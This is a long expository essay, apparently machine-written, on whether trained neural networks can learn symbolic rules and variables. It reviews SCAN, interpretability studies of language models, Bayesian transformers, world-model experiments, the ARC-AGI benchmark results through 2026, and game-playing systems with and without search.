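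Chen and colleagues describe three levels of evidence for general intelligence, according to a summary by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy. The next includes gold medals in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They judge that leading language models have reached the first two. They also reject several common objections by comparing models with people. They argue that models can be intelligent even though they make things up, since people have false memories, and even though they lack bodies, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

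Molaison's case helps their argument. After his operation, he would have done very badly on much of the memory storage domain, but few people would say he lacked general intelligence. However, he had already learned a great deal before the operation, and could not have done so without the ability to store new memories.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* that good test results are not enough. In a longer version of the reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, including ones they had never seen. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. They also point out that companies train models on material that closely resembles the tests, so the scores overstate how well the models perform in real use.

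Their most relevant evidence comes from comparing how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident answers. This is a real weakness, but it is a better argument for broader tests than against measuring behaviour, because confidence is also a behaviour and the researchers detected the difference by testing for it.

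They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. That is weak evidence about intelligence, since productivity also depends on prices, laws and how quickly companies change. The underlying disagreement is about standards. Chen and colleagues compare models with what individual people can do, whereas their critics want reliable performance in unfamiliar situations, which the tests may not measure.

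The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun said in December 2025 that human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they cannot remember enough possible sequences of moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent, but argued that the brain's design could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

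LeCun and three co-authors argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that time and memory are always limited, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a rule might assign yes or no to each possible setting of a row of 60 switches. A typical rule of this kind has no pattern, so to apply it a person would have to memorize 2⁶⁰ answers, or about 144 petabytes, far more than a brain could plausibly store.

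LeCun's side is right about the numbers, but almost none of those rules would be useful to anyone, so failing to learn them is a very mild kind of specialization. Hassabis's argument also proves less than it seems to, because a laptop can compute anything computable given the right program and enough memory, but that doesn't mean it can learn to do so. The useful comparison is how quickly systems learn what people or societies need, which neither argument measures.

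Hassabis and LeCun agree more about today's AI than about the term "general intelligence". Hassabis told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, according to Fortune (2026). He agrees with LeCun that today's models fall well short of people, and with Chen and colleagues that general intelligence exists.

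## Can a trained network learn these operations by itself?

People who say that a neural network cannot apply a rule may mean that no setting of its weights would do it, that training will not find such a setting, or that a trained network will do it only some of the time. For example, a programmer could set the weights of Marcus's copying network by hand so that it copies 1111 correctly, but gradient descent did not find such weights. Most experiments test only one of these three claims.

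### New combinations of familiar parts

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) turned Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematicity into a test called SCAN. A network has to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions (JUMP JUMP). A small grammar generates all 20,910 commands from 13 words, so a learner that works out the rules can follow every command.

The test used recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network scored 99.8% on the rest. The networks did much worse when they were trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested on commands that need 24 or more, where the best score was 20.8%. In the hardest test, the training data included "run twice" and "walk around left" but showed "jump" only by itself. A person who knows what "twice" means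 could follow "jump twice" without seeing an example, but the best network got only 1.2% of the longer "jump" commands right. Adding eight of these commands to the training data raised the score to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%.

The networks' mistakes were also odd. One network could follow "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

The "jump" test may have been unfair, because seeing a word only in isolation gives a network little evidence that it works like "walk" and "run". Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, attribute many such failures to the training data. They count how many different ways of building each type of phrase appear in training. "A cat" and "the mice" count as one way of building a noun phrase, and "a cat on a mat" counts as another. In variants of SCAN and two similar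 datasets, transformers handled new combinations better when this number was higher, and the effect was about as strong for new sentence structures as for new words. A good score on SCAN may not prove much either, since *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that the test does not necessarily require strong generalization.

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) later got far better results from an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million weights. They trained it on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In one task, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "repeat the previous circle three times". The network received a set of worked examples and had to interpret new instructions, some of which combined words in ways the examples did not. Because the meanings changed from task to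 task, the network could lower its loss only by getting better at inferring rules from examples, which researchers call meta-learning.

In the final test, the network's weights stayed fixed and the grammar was new. The network gave exactly the right answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% for 25 people. It made some of the same kinds of mistake as people, partly because Lake and Baroni had mixed typical human errors into its training. The best of their trained networks made no mistakes when it always gave its most probable answer. A version of the same training cut the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test from 99.27% to 0.22%, but the network still failed every command in the test of longer action sequences.

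*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) found that the network struggled with rules even slightly outside its training. For example, no rule in training could produce more than eight circles, so the network could have trained on "repeat five times" but never on "repeat nine times". It was also inconsistent on many problems like those it had trained on. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt and Wüst, 2025) similarly concludes that such networks succeed, if at all, only in a very restricted setting. Lake and Baroni themselves say that meta-learning alone will not enable a standard network to handle tasks unlike the ones it trained on.

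Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that a network's good behaviour does not explain why human minds are systematic, which was Fodor and Pylyshyn's question. They are right about the original argument, but the objection matters more to psychologists than to people building capable machines.

### Does special training count as another method?

The 2023 network contains no symbolic component, and gradient descent set all its weights, so the finished system is pure deep learning. But people designed the symbolic program that generated all its training tasks. If each new ability needed its own task generator, designers would still be building in abilities one by one, through the training data instead of the code.

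Evidence from LLMs suggests that explicit meta-learning is not always necessary. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that the same kind of skill can come from meta-learning, but also appears in LLMs after training on large amounts of ordinary text. Text often introduces a term and then uses it, which may work as a natural form of meta-learning. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. It also points out that language and program code are products of symbolic systems. An LLM's training data therefore contains symbols, as does the material people learn from.

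Denny Zhou and colleagues reported in *Least-to-Most Prompting* (2022) that an OpenAI model solved 99.7% of SCAN's longer commands after 14 worked examples that showed how to split a command into parts. SCAN had been online for years, and the model wrote its answers in a shorthand that a short script expanded. Even so, no one had trained the model specifically to follow SCAN commands.

### Variables inside a language model

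Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for something like variables inside Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave the model two examples of a pattern and the start of a third, such as "cup moon cup, tree salt tree, lamp fish". The rule is ABA, so the next word is "lamp". With an ABB rule, like the infants' "la ta ta", it would be "fish". The words were random, so the model couldn't rely on which words usually go together, but it was still right 95% of the time.

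The work seemed to happen in three stages. Each relied on a different group of attention heads, which are the separate attention calculations that a transformer runs in parallel:

1. In early layers, heads compare the words within each example and label the third word according to which earlier word it matches. In "cup moon cup" it matches the first, so its label is in effect "A".
2. In middle layers, heads use the labels from the finished examples to predict that another A comes next.
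3. In late layers, heads find the word that plays the part of A in the unfinished example, which is "lamp".

A program that uses variables does much the same thing when it works out which variable it needs and then looks up the value.

To check that the model used these labels, Yang and colleagues paired prompts in which the same word played different parts, as "cup" does at the end of "cup moon cup" and "moon cup cup". They copied the output of the early heads from one prompt into the other. This pushed the model towards the answer for the other rule, even though the word in that position was the same. As they switched off more of the most important heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off the least important heads in the same layers instead, it took almost all of the model's heads to get the same effect.

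The labels still carried traces of the particular words, so they were not completely abstract. The study covered only one model and one very simple task.

### Words and their roles

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked how a network's vectors can represent the structure of a whole sentence. If a network simply added up the vectors for the words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same total. Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, proposed a solution in 1990, which is to multiply each word's vector by a vector for its role before adding. Suppose "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes:

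$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column now holds the subject and the second the object, and "dogs chase cats" swaps the columns. Real networks use much longer vectors and separate the roles less neatly, but the arithmetic is the same.

McCoy and colleagues found that formulas of this type closely matched vectors in seven LLMs, though nobody had designed the models to work this way. In the most detailed test, they replaced the vectors that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b had computed for its input with the formula's output. The model's scores on arithmetic, logic, code and grammar tasks fell by at most 2.36 percentage points. They also edited sentences inside the model. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as a description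 of the object and added it as a description of the subject. The model then usually responded as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, it gave the expected answer 90.3% of the time.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that the networks' symbols are only approximate, because the networks did not always behave as an ordinary symbolic program would. The researchers also had to propose the roles in advance, and they chose tasks with an obvious structure. This kind of structure does not guarantee that a network will handle new combinations. They suggest that training may organize only the combinations in the training data, which would explain how a network could have neat internal structure and still fail a test like SCAN.

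### When training finds a rule

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. They then swapped the internal label for A with the one for B and counted how often the network switched to the other rule's answer. It never switched with a vocabulary of 50 words, switched 5% of the time with 100, and nearly always switched with 500 or more. With a small vocabulary, the networks first learned a statistical shortcut and developed the labels only if training continued long after they had mastered the task.

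In another experiment, half the words appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. The networks scored close to 100% on new examples of the same kind, but swapping the labels rarely changed their answers. Networks with a small vocabulary failed when the words switched roles. An ordinary test score therefore can't show whether a network has learned the rule or a shortcut.

The network's design mattered much less. Even a multilayer perceptron with no attention developed the labels when it had 10,000 words to learn from. The same type of network failed Marcus's copying test, but Li and Webb's version represented a word the same way in every position, which Marcus's did not do for digits. Li and Webb's transformers reproduced only the first of the three stages in Llama3-70B, and they applied the rule differently.

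Together, these studies support Marcus's view that following abstract rules requires something like variables, but they count against the stronger view that designers have to supply them.

### Bayesian answers without a sampler

Training can also teach a network to do what the algorithms for probabilistic programs do. Samuel Müller and colleagues showed how in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2022). The earlier example of the suspicious coin is enough to explain the method:

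1. A program picks a coin at random and flips it six times.
2. The network receives the first five results and gives a probability that the sixth is heads.
3. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual sixth result.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, and the program starts again with a new coin.

The training data doesn't show which coin the program picked, but 77% of the runs that begin with five heads continue with a sixth. On these runs, the network's average loss is 0.69 if it always answers 50%, 0.61 if it answers 90%, and 0.54, the lowest possible, if it answers 77%. Bayes' rule also gives 77%. The same reasoning applies to anything a program can simulate, because this loss is always lowest when the network's probabilities match the real frequencies. After training, the network answers in a single pass, with no sampling.

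Müller and colleagues used whole datasets instead of coin flips. Their networks nearly matched the exact answer on problems where one can be calculated, and on some harder problems they were more than 200 times as fast as existing approximations. TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, applies the idea to tables such as patient records. It was trained on more than 100 million artificial tables, many generated from random causal graphs. On real classification problems with up to 10,000 rows, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the best conventional methods tuned for four hours.

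The networks learned to do the inference, but people wrote the programs that generated the training data, and those programs contain the prior assumptions. If real data look very different from the training data, the network may not give a sensible answer. A probabilistic program is also easier to change, because its author can edit it, whereas the network would need more training.

Ordinary LLMs have not learned the skill as precisely. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested several older models on simple sequences such as coin flips. A Bayesian reasoner's predictions should not drift on average as it imagines further flips, because imagined flips contain no new information. The models' predictions did drift, so the models were not following Bayes' rule exactly.

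### A game board and a map of Manhattan

A network that predicts a sequence well may have learned how the process that produces the sequence works, or it may have learned many smaller patterns. Kenneth Li and colleagues examined this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with the board game Othello, in which players capture their opponent's pieces by trapping them between their own. They trained a transformer on the moves of 20 million randomly generated legal games, written as lists of squares, and never gave it the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. It did almost as well on games that began with an opening move left out of training, so it had not simply memorized games.

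Li and colleagues then trained a second, small network to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the transformer's internal vectors. It was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about a quarter when the transformer was untrained. When they edited the vectors to change the colour of a piece, the transformer's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board. This is good evidence that the transformer used the board representation to predict moves.

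*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) found signs that the transformer computed the state of the board using many separate local rules, each covering a few squares and particular moves, rather than the tidy rules a person would write down.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a clearer gap between prediction and understanding in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. The networks almost always suggested legal turns and could find valid routes between new pairs of places. But the map the researchers reconstructed from one network's directions included streets that do not exist, some of them running over other streets. Such errors made detours hard to handle. A network trained on the shortest routes reached its destination nearly 100% of the time, but only about two-thirds of the time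 when random detours replaced 1% of its turns.

A network trained on random wandering handled detours much better, probably because it had seen far more ways to get from one place to another. This fits Li and Webb's results, and may help explain why a network trained on random Othello games learned so much about the board. But varied data did not fix everything, since the map with the impossible streets came from this network.

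In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. The predicted forces did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formula that fitted them best changed from one sample of solar systems to another. This is weaker evidence than the map, because planets move in regular ellipses and a network can extend an ellipse without representing forces at all. But a physicist can also apply Newton's law to rockets and tides, and there was no sign that this network could.

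### The limits of a fixed number of layers

Mathematical limits prevent a transformer from solving some problems, no matter how it is trained. Suppose five different objects are under five cups, and someone reads out a long list of instructions for rearranging them. An ordinary program records the current order and updates it after each instruction, so a longer list takes more steps. A transformer uses the same number of layers to produce its next token, however long the list is.

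Each layer can do many operations at once. For example, it could combine neighbouring pairs of instructions into single ones, halving the list. At that rate, 1,000 instructions take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly as the list gets longer, but any fixed number of layers is eventually too few. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. If a widely believed conjecture is right, the cups problem is not in that class when the list can be of any length.

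This limit is not very restrictive in practice, since a model with dozens of layers could in principle handle enormous lists of instructions. It is more restrictive for problems with no known way to combine steps, such as predicting the output of an arbitrary computer program.

Writing out intermediate steps relaxes the limit. If the model writes down the new order of the cups after each instruction, each step requires only one simple update, and the text records the result. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a number of written steps proportional to the length of the list is enough for problems like the cups. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows the same way. In training experiments by Zhiyuan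 Li and colleagues in 2024, shallow transformers learned to solve the five-object problem when they wrote out the steps and mostly failed when they did not.

These proofs show what a network could do with some setting of its weights. They do not guarantee that a trained model will get every step right, and the models in Apple's puzzle experiment made mistakes. The strongest argument for ordinary program code is still its reliability over long calculations.

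### What would count against each side

The claim that designers must build in rules would be much harder to defend if a network trained on broad data could learn a new rule from a prompt and apply it almost perfectly to inputs hundreds of times longer than any in its training. The network would be allowed to write out its steps but not to run code, because a code interpreter is itself symbolic. The rule would also have to be of a kind for which nobody had already written a task generator, or the result would be open to the same doubts as Lake and Baroni's.

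The claim that training is enough would be weaker if errors on such tests stopped falling while models and the variety of their data kept growing, especially if a hybrid with the same data and computation kept improving. It would also be weaker if a much larger network, trained on every kind of route through a city, still implied streets that do not exist. To test probabilistic reasoning, researchers could describe an unfamiliar prior to a model in words and compare its predictions with the exact answer. If they matched for many such priors, the model would not need a separate inference algorithm for problems of that size. If the model needed retraining for each new prior, probabilistic programs would keep their advantage.

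## The ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of the dispute

Nobody has yet run a test that meets all of those conditions, but the ARC-AGI puzzles come fairly close, and researchers have tried most of the methods in this debate on them. Chollet published the first set in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. He gave every puzzle its own rule and only a few examples, so that remembering old puzzles would help little with new ones.

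### A puzzle with its own rule

Each puzzle uses coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. A few pairs of grids show a "before" and an "after", and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a made-up example, much smaller than most, with numbers for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
0 3 0    0 0 0       2 0 0    0 0 0       4 0 0    ? ? ?
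0 0 0 →  0 0 0       0 0 8 →  2 0 0       6 0 0 →  ? ? ?
0 0 5    0 3 5       2 0 0    2 0 8       0 0 1    ? ? ?
```

The first example fits at least two rules, one in which everything falls as far as it can and one in which the top row moves to the bottom. The second example rules out the top-row rule, because the 8 starts in the middle row and also drops. In the test grid, the 4 and the 6 therefore fall one cell each, and the rows of the answer are 0 0 0, 4 0 0 and 6 0 1.

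Neither example shows that the 4 stays above the 6. People assume it does because they know that falling objects don't pass through each other. Chollet let the puzzles rely on this kind of basic knowledge about objects, counting and simple geometry, but not on language or facts about the world.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger point out that this format is awkward for both camps because programmers cannot write the rules in advance, and two to six examples are far too few to train a network in the usual way.

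The test also depends on keeping some puzzles secret. According to the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), the benchmark's second version has 1,000 training puzzles and three test sets of 120 puzzles each. Anyone can see the public set. A few outside companies may have seen the semi-private set, because testing a commercial model means sending it the puzzles. No third party has seen the private set. Scores on different sets are therefore not strictly comparable.

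### From program search to training on each puzzle

A symbolic program won the first contest, in 2020, with a score of about 20%. Its author wrote a set of grid operations by hand, and the program searched for a combination that reproduced the examples. This works well when a short combination exists, but the number of candidates grows quickly with length. DreamCoder's library was designed to reduce this problem. The search also fails if the author left out an operation the puzzle needs.

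*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reports that developers scaled up base LLMs more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best scores on the puzzles stayed at around 34%. This is some of the clearest evidence against the view that pretraining alone is enough for general intelligence.

Scores rose sharply in 2024, when a team called the ARChitects won with 53.5%. The team trained a language model to write grids as text. For each new puzzle, its system trained the model a little further on that puzzle's examples, searched for probable answers, and favored those that remained probable when it rotated or flipped the grids. Another team scored 55.5% but kept its code private, so it could not claim a prize.

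The ARChitects' system was still deep learning, but its weights changed for every puzzle, whereas an ordinary chatbot's weights stay the same from one puzzle to the next. The result supported Chollet's view that a system has to adapt to each new problem, but not the idea that it needs hand-written rules to do so.

### Reasoning models and refinement loops

Within weeks, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 75.7% at about $200 per puzzle, according to Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*. It adapted by writing out long reasoning, with no change to its weights. In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the contests, released ARC-AGI-2. Its puzzles usually combine two or more rules, and the designers removed those that brute-force search could solve. The public release of o3 scored only about 3%, although at least two people without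 special training had solved each puzzle.

The Foundation called 2025 the year of the "refinement loop", in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and uses the mistakes to revise it. Jeremy Berman's 2024 system, for example, had a language model write Python programs and improve the most promising ones, and it scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1. In 2025 Berman replaced the Python with instructions in plain English and scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The language models had also improved a great deal in between, so the higher score may not be due to the switch to English. At the end of the year, ARC Prize listed the best commercial model at 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and a refinement system at 54%.

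A refinement loop is in principle a hybrid, because ordinary code can compare each proposed grid with the right one. But this comparison is trivial, and the network does the hard work of finding the rule.

Some researchers instead built knowledge of grids into small networks. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million weights that tracks each grid's two-dimensional layout. After about four hours on one chip, with no pretraining on text, it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. As with convolution, built-in structure helped greatly when data was scarce, but it helped much less with puzzles that combine several rules.

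### The 2026 contest

By November 2026, the best commercial models had largely solved ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 and 93.8% for Claude Fable 5.2. The contest is harder in one respect, because entries cannot call such models. They must solve 240 hidden puzzles in twelve hours on four modest graphics chips, without internet access. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) calculates that a reasoning model with 27 billion weights can write only about 62,000 tokens per test grid under these limits.

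The Foundation announced the results on December 4. The top entry, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Three other teams passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that all the winning systems are open source and can run offline, and credits the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", but does not explain how Fields Model divides the work between networks and code. The score is therefore strong evidence of what a small offline system can do but, on its own, weak evidence about which method produced the result.

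Nguyen and Trinh began their own, lower-scoring entries with the 2025 winner's network, which has 4 billion weights and trains further on each puzzle. Extra training on 1,920 real puzzles and better scheduling raised its average score on the semi-private set from 28.96% to 33.06%. They also raised the score of a 27-billion-weight reasoning model from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly by changing how they ran it. For example, they had it write a Python program after each answer, and the system checked this program on the puzzle's examples. Their best result, 56.67%, came from a larger reasoning model with a tool for checking programs.

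They also wrote a generator that produced 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 distinct rules, but training on these puzzles worked no better than training on the real ones. Generating more tasks did not produce more general skill in this case, possibly because the artificial puzzles were too different from the real ones. The output grid had the same dimensions as the input in about 10% of the generated pairs, compared with about 70% in the public test set.

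Case and Danger also entered AlexNot, a purely symbolic system with no neural network, which searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the 2025 winner's network, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which Case and Danger take as evidence that the two methods work better together. The evidence is thin, because Nguyen and Trinh found that the network averaged 28.96% without AlexNot, and that scores from repeated runs of the same setup had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. The combination's 2.57-point gain could easily be luck.

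### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. For each level, the score compares the AI's number of actions with that of the median person who completed it:

$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2$$

If the median person takes 20 actions, an AI that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. A low score can therefore result from taking many more actions than people do, as well as from failure. An AI that uses fewer actions than people cannot score more than 100% overall. A typical person would score less than 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

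Leading models scored under 1% when the games came out. In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes their errors. In one game, Opus 4.7 worked out within six steps that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never inferred that it had to line up the container before pouring. In another, GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combinations of keys for Breakout. Critics of deep learning had predicted failures like these, in which a system detects patterns but does not combine them into a working model of cause and effect.

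The failures did not last long. With the Foundation's standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Faisal reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%. The standard harness contains no planner or logic engine, so these gains came mainly from the models.

The models also began to write in symbols. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model saves, and GPT-6 Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand of its own. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the example "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving two mechanisms that the model named by their colour numbers. Another note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. Opus 5 had earlier turned games into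 algebra and written its own equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

ARC Prize calls Astra's notes a compact symbolic model of the game, though not a full programming language. ARC Prize doesn't report how well Astra would have done without the shorthand, so it is unclear how much the shorthand contributed to the score.

In a separate test, the researchers let Astra run code, and it went further. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened.

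### Keeping the reasoning between moves

Until the summer, the Foundation's harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record became too long. OpenAI objected that its model had to work out the game afresh on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Some reports said this beat Opus 5's 30.2%, but the comparison is unfair because Opus 5 earned that score on the semi-private games. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games than on the semi-private ones.

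Chollet accepted part of the objection. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but considers general settings fair if every customer can use them. The Foundation now publishes a second score, from a "provider adapter" that keeps the model's reasoning and summarizes long conversations.

The usual headline for GPT-6 Astra compares 62.7% with 99.9%, but those runs used different amounts of reasoning. ARC Prize's results on the semi-private games allow a fairer comparison:

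| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter added about 36 points at the maximum effort setting and 45 at the high one. With the adapter, the level of effort hardly mattered. At the "none" setting, the model presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain there probably came from a better record of the game. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100% with an adapter, compared with 70.3% without one.

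With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The Foundation had expected people to still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

### Two readings of the same scores

People who think general intelligence needs more than a trained network can cite the adapter, because roughly the last 30 points depended on this software, which stored the model's work outside its weights. But the adapter supplied no rules, plans or knowledge of the games. It gave the network back what it had seen and written, so the result is better evidence that the network lacked memory than that it lacked the ability to reason.

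What the models wrote gives supporters of symbols a stronger argument. To master an unfamiliar game, Astra used something very like variables, rules and step-by-step plans, and it wrote ordinary programs when it could. Astra's notation, like the variable-like labels inside Llama3-70B, supports Marcus's view that symbols are needed, but not the idea that designers must supply them. The older contests also suggest that designers need not supply them, because trained networks overtook search over hand-written operations.

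Hand-made structure can still help weaker models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a system that uses basic ideas about objects and space to organize the raw grid for an open model. It scored 16.53% on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, while early entries that used open models with another harness scored at most 0.27%. Tufa Labs won the offline ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. But hand-made structure may fit only the games its makers know. When the Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it reported that one hand-made harness had scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

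Training can be too specific in the same way. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games without seeing the hidden ones. The Decoder reports a check by Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning's result makes it harder to treat a high score as proof of general skill, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic trained for the benchmark, and it doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra.

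The scoring also leaves out part of Chollet's definition of intelligence, because it doesn't measure how much text, code and practice a model needed before it started the game.

ARC Prize considers Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization but is "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and clear endings, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is often untrue outside a game. The Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, its tasks will require a system to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

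## How much of a system's success comes from the software around the network?

The ARC-AGI-3 adapter preserved only what a model had seen and written, but other systems add software to a network that searches, calculates or checks. Developers have attempted much the same tasks in games, mathematics and programming with and without such software, which gives a rough idea of how much it contributes.

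### Go and chess

AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, combined neural networks with a tree search. The networks suggested moves and evaluated positions, and the search used the results to decide what to explore further. Programmers wrote the code for the search and the rules of Go by hand.

DeepMind later measured how much the search contributed. AlphaGo Zero (2017), which learned entirely from games against itself, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Elo ratings predict results from the difference d between two players:

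$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

A player rated 400 Elo points below its opponent should win about 9% of games. AlphaGo Zero's network without search was rated 2,130 points below the full system, so it should win about one game in 200,000 against it. Even so, the network alone was nearly as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo with search, which was rated 3,144 and beat the European champion, so two years of better training had almost made up for the search that the older version needed.

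Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million weights to play chess without search. They had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, rate every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, then trained the transformer to predict the resulting 15.3 billion ratings. To play, the transformer rates each legal move once and a short program picks the move with the highest rating. Almost every new game reaches positions that were not in the training data, so the transformer could not rely on memory.

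In fast games on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The researchers suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that the two sets of ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They also ran a tournament between programs. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero normally combine networks with search, and the table shows the stronger of each engine's networks playing alone:

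| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's transformer | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
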